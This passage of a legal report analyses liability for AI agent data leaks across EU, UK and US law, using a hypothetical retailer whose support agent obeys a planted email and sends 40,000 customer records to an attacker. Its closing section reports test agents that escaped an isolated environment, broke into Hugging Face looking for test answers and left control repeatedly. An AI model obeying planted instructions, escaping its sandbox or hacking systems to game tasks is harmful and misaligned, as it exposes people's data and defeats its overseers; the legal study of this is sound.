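| 100 to 249 | A full recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO 27001 |

Neither law requires the framework to mention AI agents, so a company should not lose the protection because the framework leaves them out. NIST's framework covers the relevant controls in general terms, including an inventory of systems and least privilege. A retailer that listed its agent in the inventory, limited the agent's access and reviewed its connectors would have a good argument that it had followed the framework.

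A certificate the retailer earned before installing the agent would help much less. If a support manager later connected the mailbox and the customer database without review, the customer's lawyers could argue that the retailer had stopped following its own programme. Ohio's law also requires the programme to guard against anticipated threats, and published warnings make prompt injection hard to overlook.

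Companies in Ohio have a year to adapt after a framework listed in the state's statute is revised. NIST's planned controls for agents may not trigger this one-year period, because they would supplement its existing catalogue, not replace it. A court could still use them to decide whether an old programme reasonably conformed to the framework.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds relatively few duties for the retailer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

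| Duty | Start date | Effect on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | February 2025, with additions in December 2026 | None in ordinary customer service |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, reworded in July 2026 | Applies now |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies now, mainly to whoever supplies the agent |
| Deployer duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions | 2 December 2027 | None unless the agent takes on such work |
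| Deployer duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | None |

The law firm Cooley says the training duty has shifted towards the European Commission and member states. But the amended text still requires deployers to take measures to develop their staff's understanding, though they need not guarantee any particular level. For the retailer, this should at least mean that the support manager knows why adding a web-search tool can be dangerous.

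Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the postponed duties. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to assess creditworthiness, must also study the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

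An ordinary support agent is not high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer let it decide which customers may buy on credit. For systems already in use on the start date, most of these duties apply only after a significant design change. The GDPR has no such exemption, so its security duty covers the agent throughout.

### The first days after a leak

Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the retailer's staff confirm that a planted email made the agent send all 40,000 records to an attacker. The customers live in several countries, so several deadlines start running at the same time.

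| Who must be told | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| The data-protection authority in the EU or UK | 72 hours, so 9 a.m. on Thursday | Unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Affected people in the EU or UK | Without undue delay | If the risk to them is likely to be high |
| Affected Californians | 30 days after discovery | If the leak includes data that California's notification law covers |
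| California's attorney general | 15 days after telling consumers | If more than 500 Californians must be told |
| The FTC | 30 days after discovery | If the Safeguards Rule applies and the leak affects at least 500 consumers |
| Patients and the US health department | 60 days after discovery | If HIPAA applies; the department can be told later if fewer than 500 people are affected |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline starts when the retailer is reasonably certain that personal data has leaked. If the vendor discovers the leak, it must tell the retailer without undue delay. The first report can be incomplete, but it should describe the data, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and what the retailer has done. The retailer would probably have to tell its European customers too, because a thief with their addresses, order histories and payment status could write convincing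 fraudulent messages.

The retailer might reasonably decide that it didn't need to report a smaller leak, such as the agent sending one customer's order for garden chairs to another customer, who deleted it. The retailer would still have to record the incident, and the authority could ask to see that record.

The EU may soon relax these rules. A proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). Companies would also use a common EU form (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). For now, the deadline remains 72 hours.

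After the first report, an authority would probably ask for the same logs and permission records as a court would. It would also ask for documents the retailer should have written before the leak, such as its risk assessment, the vendor contract, test results and any audit of the staff who approved the agent's actions. The AEPD expects companies to keep reviewing their vendors' terms, which can change without notice, so checking the contract once at purchase might not satisfy it. After the leak, the retailer would have the most trouble producing a dated explanation of why an agent that answers one customer at a time needed access to all 40,000.

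## Who answers for the harm: the deployer, the vendor, the developer or the user?

A retailer that cannot explain why its agent could open 40,000 records may still argue that others should share the loss. The vendor chose the product's default settings, the model developer trained a model that followed instructions in a stranger's email, and an employee may have clicked to approve the reply. Courts will mostly ask what each party controlled and whether it used that control carefully. They have no special rule for dividing such a loss.

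| Decision about the support agent | Who usually makes it | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which records and connectors the agent has | The retailer | The vendor can offer narrower permissions or warn about risky combinations |
| How replies display links and images | The vendor | The retailer can limit the agent's data or avoid the product |
| Which destinations are allowed by default | The vendor | The retailer can tighten the list, if the product lets it |
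| How the developer trains the model to resist planted instructions | The model developer | The vendor can add a filter; the retailer can choose another model |
| Whether a particular reply or refund goes ahead | The employee who approves it | The retailer decides what the prompt displays and how many each person handles |

In its August 2026 guide for companies, OpenAI also divides responsibility according to who controls each part of the system. If the retailer runs the agent on its own infrastructure and buys only access to a model, OpenAI calls the agent "enterprise-managed". The retailer then manages the credentials, the access controls and the software around the model, while the provider runs the model and processes the data it receives.

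When a provider hosts the whole agent, an arrangement called "platform-managed", the provider often takes over responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The retailer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach and when a person must approve an action. The provider has to protect any credentials it stores, and the retailer has to make sure those credentials don't give more access than the task requires.

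This usefully explains who can fix what, but it leaves out the model's tendency to obey planted instructions, which the developer is best placed to reduce. That omission serves the interests of a company that sells models. The guide is also only advice, so it would not bind a court or a customer whose data had leaked.

### An agent is a tool, but its operators are people

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if its managers were careful. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* concludes that this rule does not apply to AI, because an AI tool is not a person. The statement comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind the courts.

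This helps the retailer less than it might seem. A customer has to show that a person or company behind the agent was careless, not just that the agent behaved badly. But the retailer answers for the carelessness of the support manager who connected the customer database, and for an employee who approves a reply without reading it.

People who use agents for their own affairs may recover less from the vendor if they upload a stranger's skill file and switch off every approval, because English courts and most American ones reduce compensation in proportion to the claimant's own fault. The retailer's customers made no such choices, and most of them probably did not know an agent was reading their emails.

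The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. It thinks companies could be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Prompt injection partly fits both cases, because a thief writes the instruction and the company's own agent carries it out. For a customer database, the exception to the misuse rule will probably matter more than the rule itself, for the same reason that the theft of employees' data did not excuse the hospital group UPMC in *Dittman*.

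### Air Canada and Workday

The best-known decision against a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned inaccurate advice rather than data theft or a leak. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. A British Columbia tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812.

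The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But the UK taskforce takes a similar view, that a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as the business's own statements. To decide whether the business was negligent, the court should look at careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not just at the false statement. If a planted instruction led the retailer's agent to give an honest customer false information about returns, the court would ask what the retailer had done to prevent it.

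*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated applicant screening to it. An agent in this legal sense is someone who acts for another. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

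Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, and the theory depends on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents. Negligence law has no identical provision for data leaks. But a vendor whose product decides which refunds to pay has taken over part of the retailer's work, and customers' lawyers will probably cite *Mobley* if that vendor claims it supplied only a tool.

### Fault or strict liability

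In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents resemble traditional products closely enough for existing law to cope with targeted changes, although many scholars believe that unpredictable agents need new liability rules. He uses law and economics, which compares legal rules by their costs and benefits to society. The difficult cases involve very complex or opaque systems, and systems whose benefits go largely to people other than the company that would pay for the harm. A hospital, for example, might abandon an agent that helps many patients if it had to pay for every error and kept little of the gain. This concern is a weak argument for leniency towards the retailer, which keeps most of what its support agent saves.

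Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people who are exposed to it without knowing, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI. The retailer's customers are much more like the patient.

On causation, Herbosch compares AI to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. Suppose an expert replays the attack on the support agent with a more resistant model, and that model does not follow the instruction in 40 of 100 runs. The customer would fail the ordinary test, which requires showing that the better model would probably have prevented the leak. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, and a court that extended this rule to AI could award 40 percent of the loss. The House of Lords refused a cancer patient this kind of compensation in 2005, so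 an English customer would probably recover nothing on the same evidence.

Herbosch's most significant proposal for developers is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American product law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, while a design defect is a design that is itself unsafe. Sellers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, so nobody has to prove carelessness, but claims over design usually require something close to such proof. The proposal might help a person whom a medical system misdiagnosed because its training data left out people like them. It fits prompt injection less well, because every current model can be tricked, which suggests a limit of the design more than a flaw in one product's data.

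Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put similar questions to more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials between March and May 2026. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, 2026) reports that most of them thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They worried more about proof. The paper lists up to seven kinds of party, including the makers of tools and of the platforms on which others build agents. An injured person may be unable to find out which was at fault, because an investigation would cost too much or involve trade secrets.

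They also discussed a case in which an agent operating a computer departed from its instructions and caused losses to third parties. Under negligence, the third parties might be unable to identify who was careless, or might lose their case because the agent's conduct was unforeseeable. Under strict liability, they would not have to argue over who was to blame. But the group feared that strict liability could expose companies to losses with no clear limit and create moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else pays.

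Strict liability would mainly change who pays for the leaks that careful companies still suffer, as the invented figures for the support agent illustrate. Outbound limits cost $60,000 a year, prevent $144,000 of expected losses and leave $16,000. A retailer that buys them has taken reasonable care, so its customers bear the remaining $16,000 under negligence, whereas the retailer bears it under strict liability. A retailer that weighed the costs correctly would buy the limits under either rule, and would not spend another $500,000 to remove the remaining risk.

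The choice of who is strictly liable matters more for safety. If the model developer had to pay for every leak, the retailer would have less reason to keep unnecessary records away from its agent, and the developer usually can't see what the retailer has connected to it. IMDA's group noted that developers can shape a model's basic behaviour but know little about how others will use it, while companies further down the chain know how it will be used but cannot easily change it. The group left open who should pay when everyone has taken suitable precautions.

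### Product liability and leaked data

European countries already have strict liability for defective products. A new EU directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer remains fully liable even if a thief contributed to the damage, and cannot exclude that liability by contract.

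These rules mostly do not cover leaked data, so they are much less useful to victims of prompt injection than they could be. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Copying a customer's address neither destroys nor corrupts it, and the directive's introductory text states that an infringement of privacy does not by itself create liability. A person could claim under the directive if an agent deleted their family photographs, but if it sent their order history to a stranger, they would have to use the GDPR unless the leak caused an injury such as a medically recognised psychological illness.

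The directive mainly targets whoever makes the product, which can include the developer of a model inside it. A deployer can legally become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Choosing among the permissions the vendor offers probably would not count as substantial modification, but rebuilding the agent around a different model might.

British product liability is narrower. The UK taskforce thinks it probably matters only when AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed in 2025 against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a teenager's death. But American product law generally excludes purely financial losses, so a customer whose bank details leaked would face the same obstacle as in a negligence claim.

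### Contracts and insurance

Suppose the retailer has to pay its customers $2 million and tries to recover the money from its vendor. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, sometimes with a higher cap for data breaches. If the retailer pays $50,000 a year, an ordinary cap would limit its claim to $50,000, and a cap of five times the fees would still leave it $1.75 million short. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms, but they hesitate to do so when both parties are businesses.

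An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Many AI vendors indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but a retailer should not assume that the promise also covers losses from prompt injection. Some contracts instead make the customer indemnify the vendor for claims arising from the customer's use of the product. The programmer of a free connector has usually disclaimed all liability in the licence.

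Caps and indemnities normally affect only the companies that agreed to them. Under the rule of privity, as IMDA explains, outsiders generally cannot enforce a contract and are not bound by it. The retailer's customers therefore cannot claim under the vendor's indemnity, but they can recover their full loss from the vendor if a court finds that it owed them a duty and broke it.

The division of fault matters when customers sue both companies. Suppose a Pennsylvania jury finds the retailer 70 percent to blame for the $2 million and the vendor 30 percent. Under state law, a party with at least 60 percent of the fault can be liable for the whole sum. The customers could collect $2 million from the retailer, which could then seek $600,000 from the vendor but would probably have to argue about the $50,000 cap. If the jury split the fault equally, each company would owe only $1 million, and the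 customers would lose half their compensation if either company went bankrupt.

Under the GDPR, a controller and a processor that are both responsible for the same damage each owe the customer the full amount, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. But a vendor acting as a processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or departed from the retailer's lawful instructions. If the retailer told the vendor to connect the entire database, the vendor's best defence is that it followed that instruction.

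Insurance may cover some of what remains. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, written by the insurance-data company Verisk, to general liability policies. These policies often exclude data breaches already, so the retailer's cyber policy matters more. That policy may count an incident as a breach only if someone entered the retailer's systems without permission. A leak by a support agent using its own valid credentials might not count, so the retailer should ask its insurer whether such a leak is covered before one occurs.

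A company can lose its whole insurance policy over a wrong answer on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A retailer that overstated how carefully its staff review replies would run the same risk.

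### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under a California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the retailer as well as the developer, because the retailer used the agent.

AB 316 prevents the retailer from arguing that the agent made the decision and that nobody is therefore responsible, but it does not make anyone strictly liable. A customer still has to prove every element of the claim, and the retailer can present evidence on causation, foreseeability or someone else's share of the fault. For example, it can argue that the vendor hid a defect or that no careful company would have anticipated the attack.

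AB 316 may change little in an ordinary prompt injection case. A retailer whose agent obeyed a planted email would blame the human thief, and the law does not prevent that. The law matters more when an agent causes harm that no human asked for, as happened in July 2026.

### The suits over Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face estimates the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and that California alleges about 700 agents took part. OpenAI found that the agents had been looking for answers to their test tasks.

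Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but the reports of the two suits don't mention the company making one. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a public record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

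Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. It mainly alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer can seek damages under that law, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge an unlawful business practice if they lost money or property because of it.

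According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident, to show that it suffered a loss of its own. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI could answer that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

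LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking by themselves. Even without that defence, the computer-crime law requires proof that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In its complaint, LASST points to OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards during the tests. A court might accept that this was deliberate risk-taking but still doubt that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents would enter another company's computers.

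LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. It also seeks legal fees, but not damages, which private claimants cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI called the intrusion a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and focuses on OpenAI's choices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted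 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its safeguards. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a wrong that interferes with the rights of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeal court used nuisance law to make three companies pay towards removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would have to persuade a court that risky software tests threaten the public in a comparable way.

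The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. In a 1973 case about an encyclopedia company's salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the company had misled. On that basis, a million misled users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion.

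OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office. But in its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted emails. Pusateri's comparison with other labs resembles the tug owner's failed defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. Both suits are at an early stage.

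A ruling on AB 316 would be the most useful outcome for deployers, since the law covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. If the court also decides that a company "knowingly" causes access under the computer-crime law when it gives an agent broad powers and ignores warnings, a retailer whose agent strayed into a supplier's system could face a similar claim. If the state wins on its allegation of misleading safety promises, companies that advertise careful human review of their agents will have more reason to check that it happens. Any such ruling would bind other California courts only if an appeal court made or upheld it, and a settlement would set no precedent.

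Both suits concern a developer's tests of experimental models with some safeguards removed, and nobody had tricked the agents with a planted email. Neither suit addresses what reasonable care requires of a company that sets up an ordinary office or customer-service agent. The claims rest on unfair competition, computer access and nuisance, so the courts can decide them without defining negligence or putting a value on a customer's leaked data. LASST describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer, so the court will not have to divide the loss among a retailer, its vendor and the company that trained the model.
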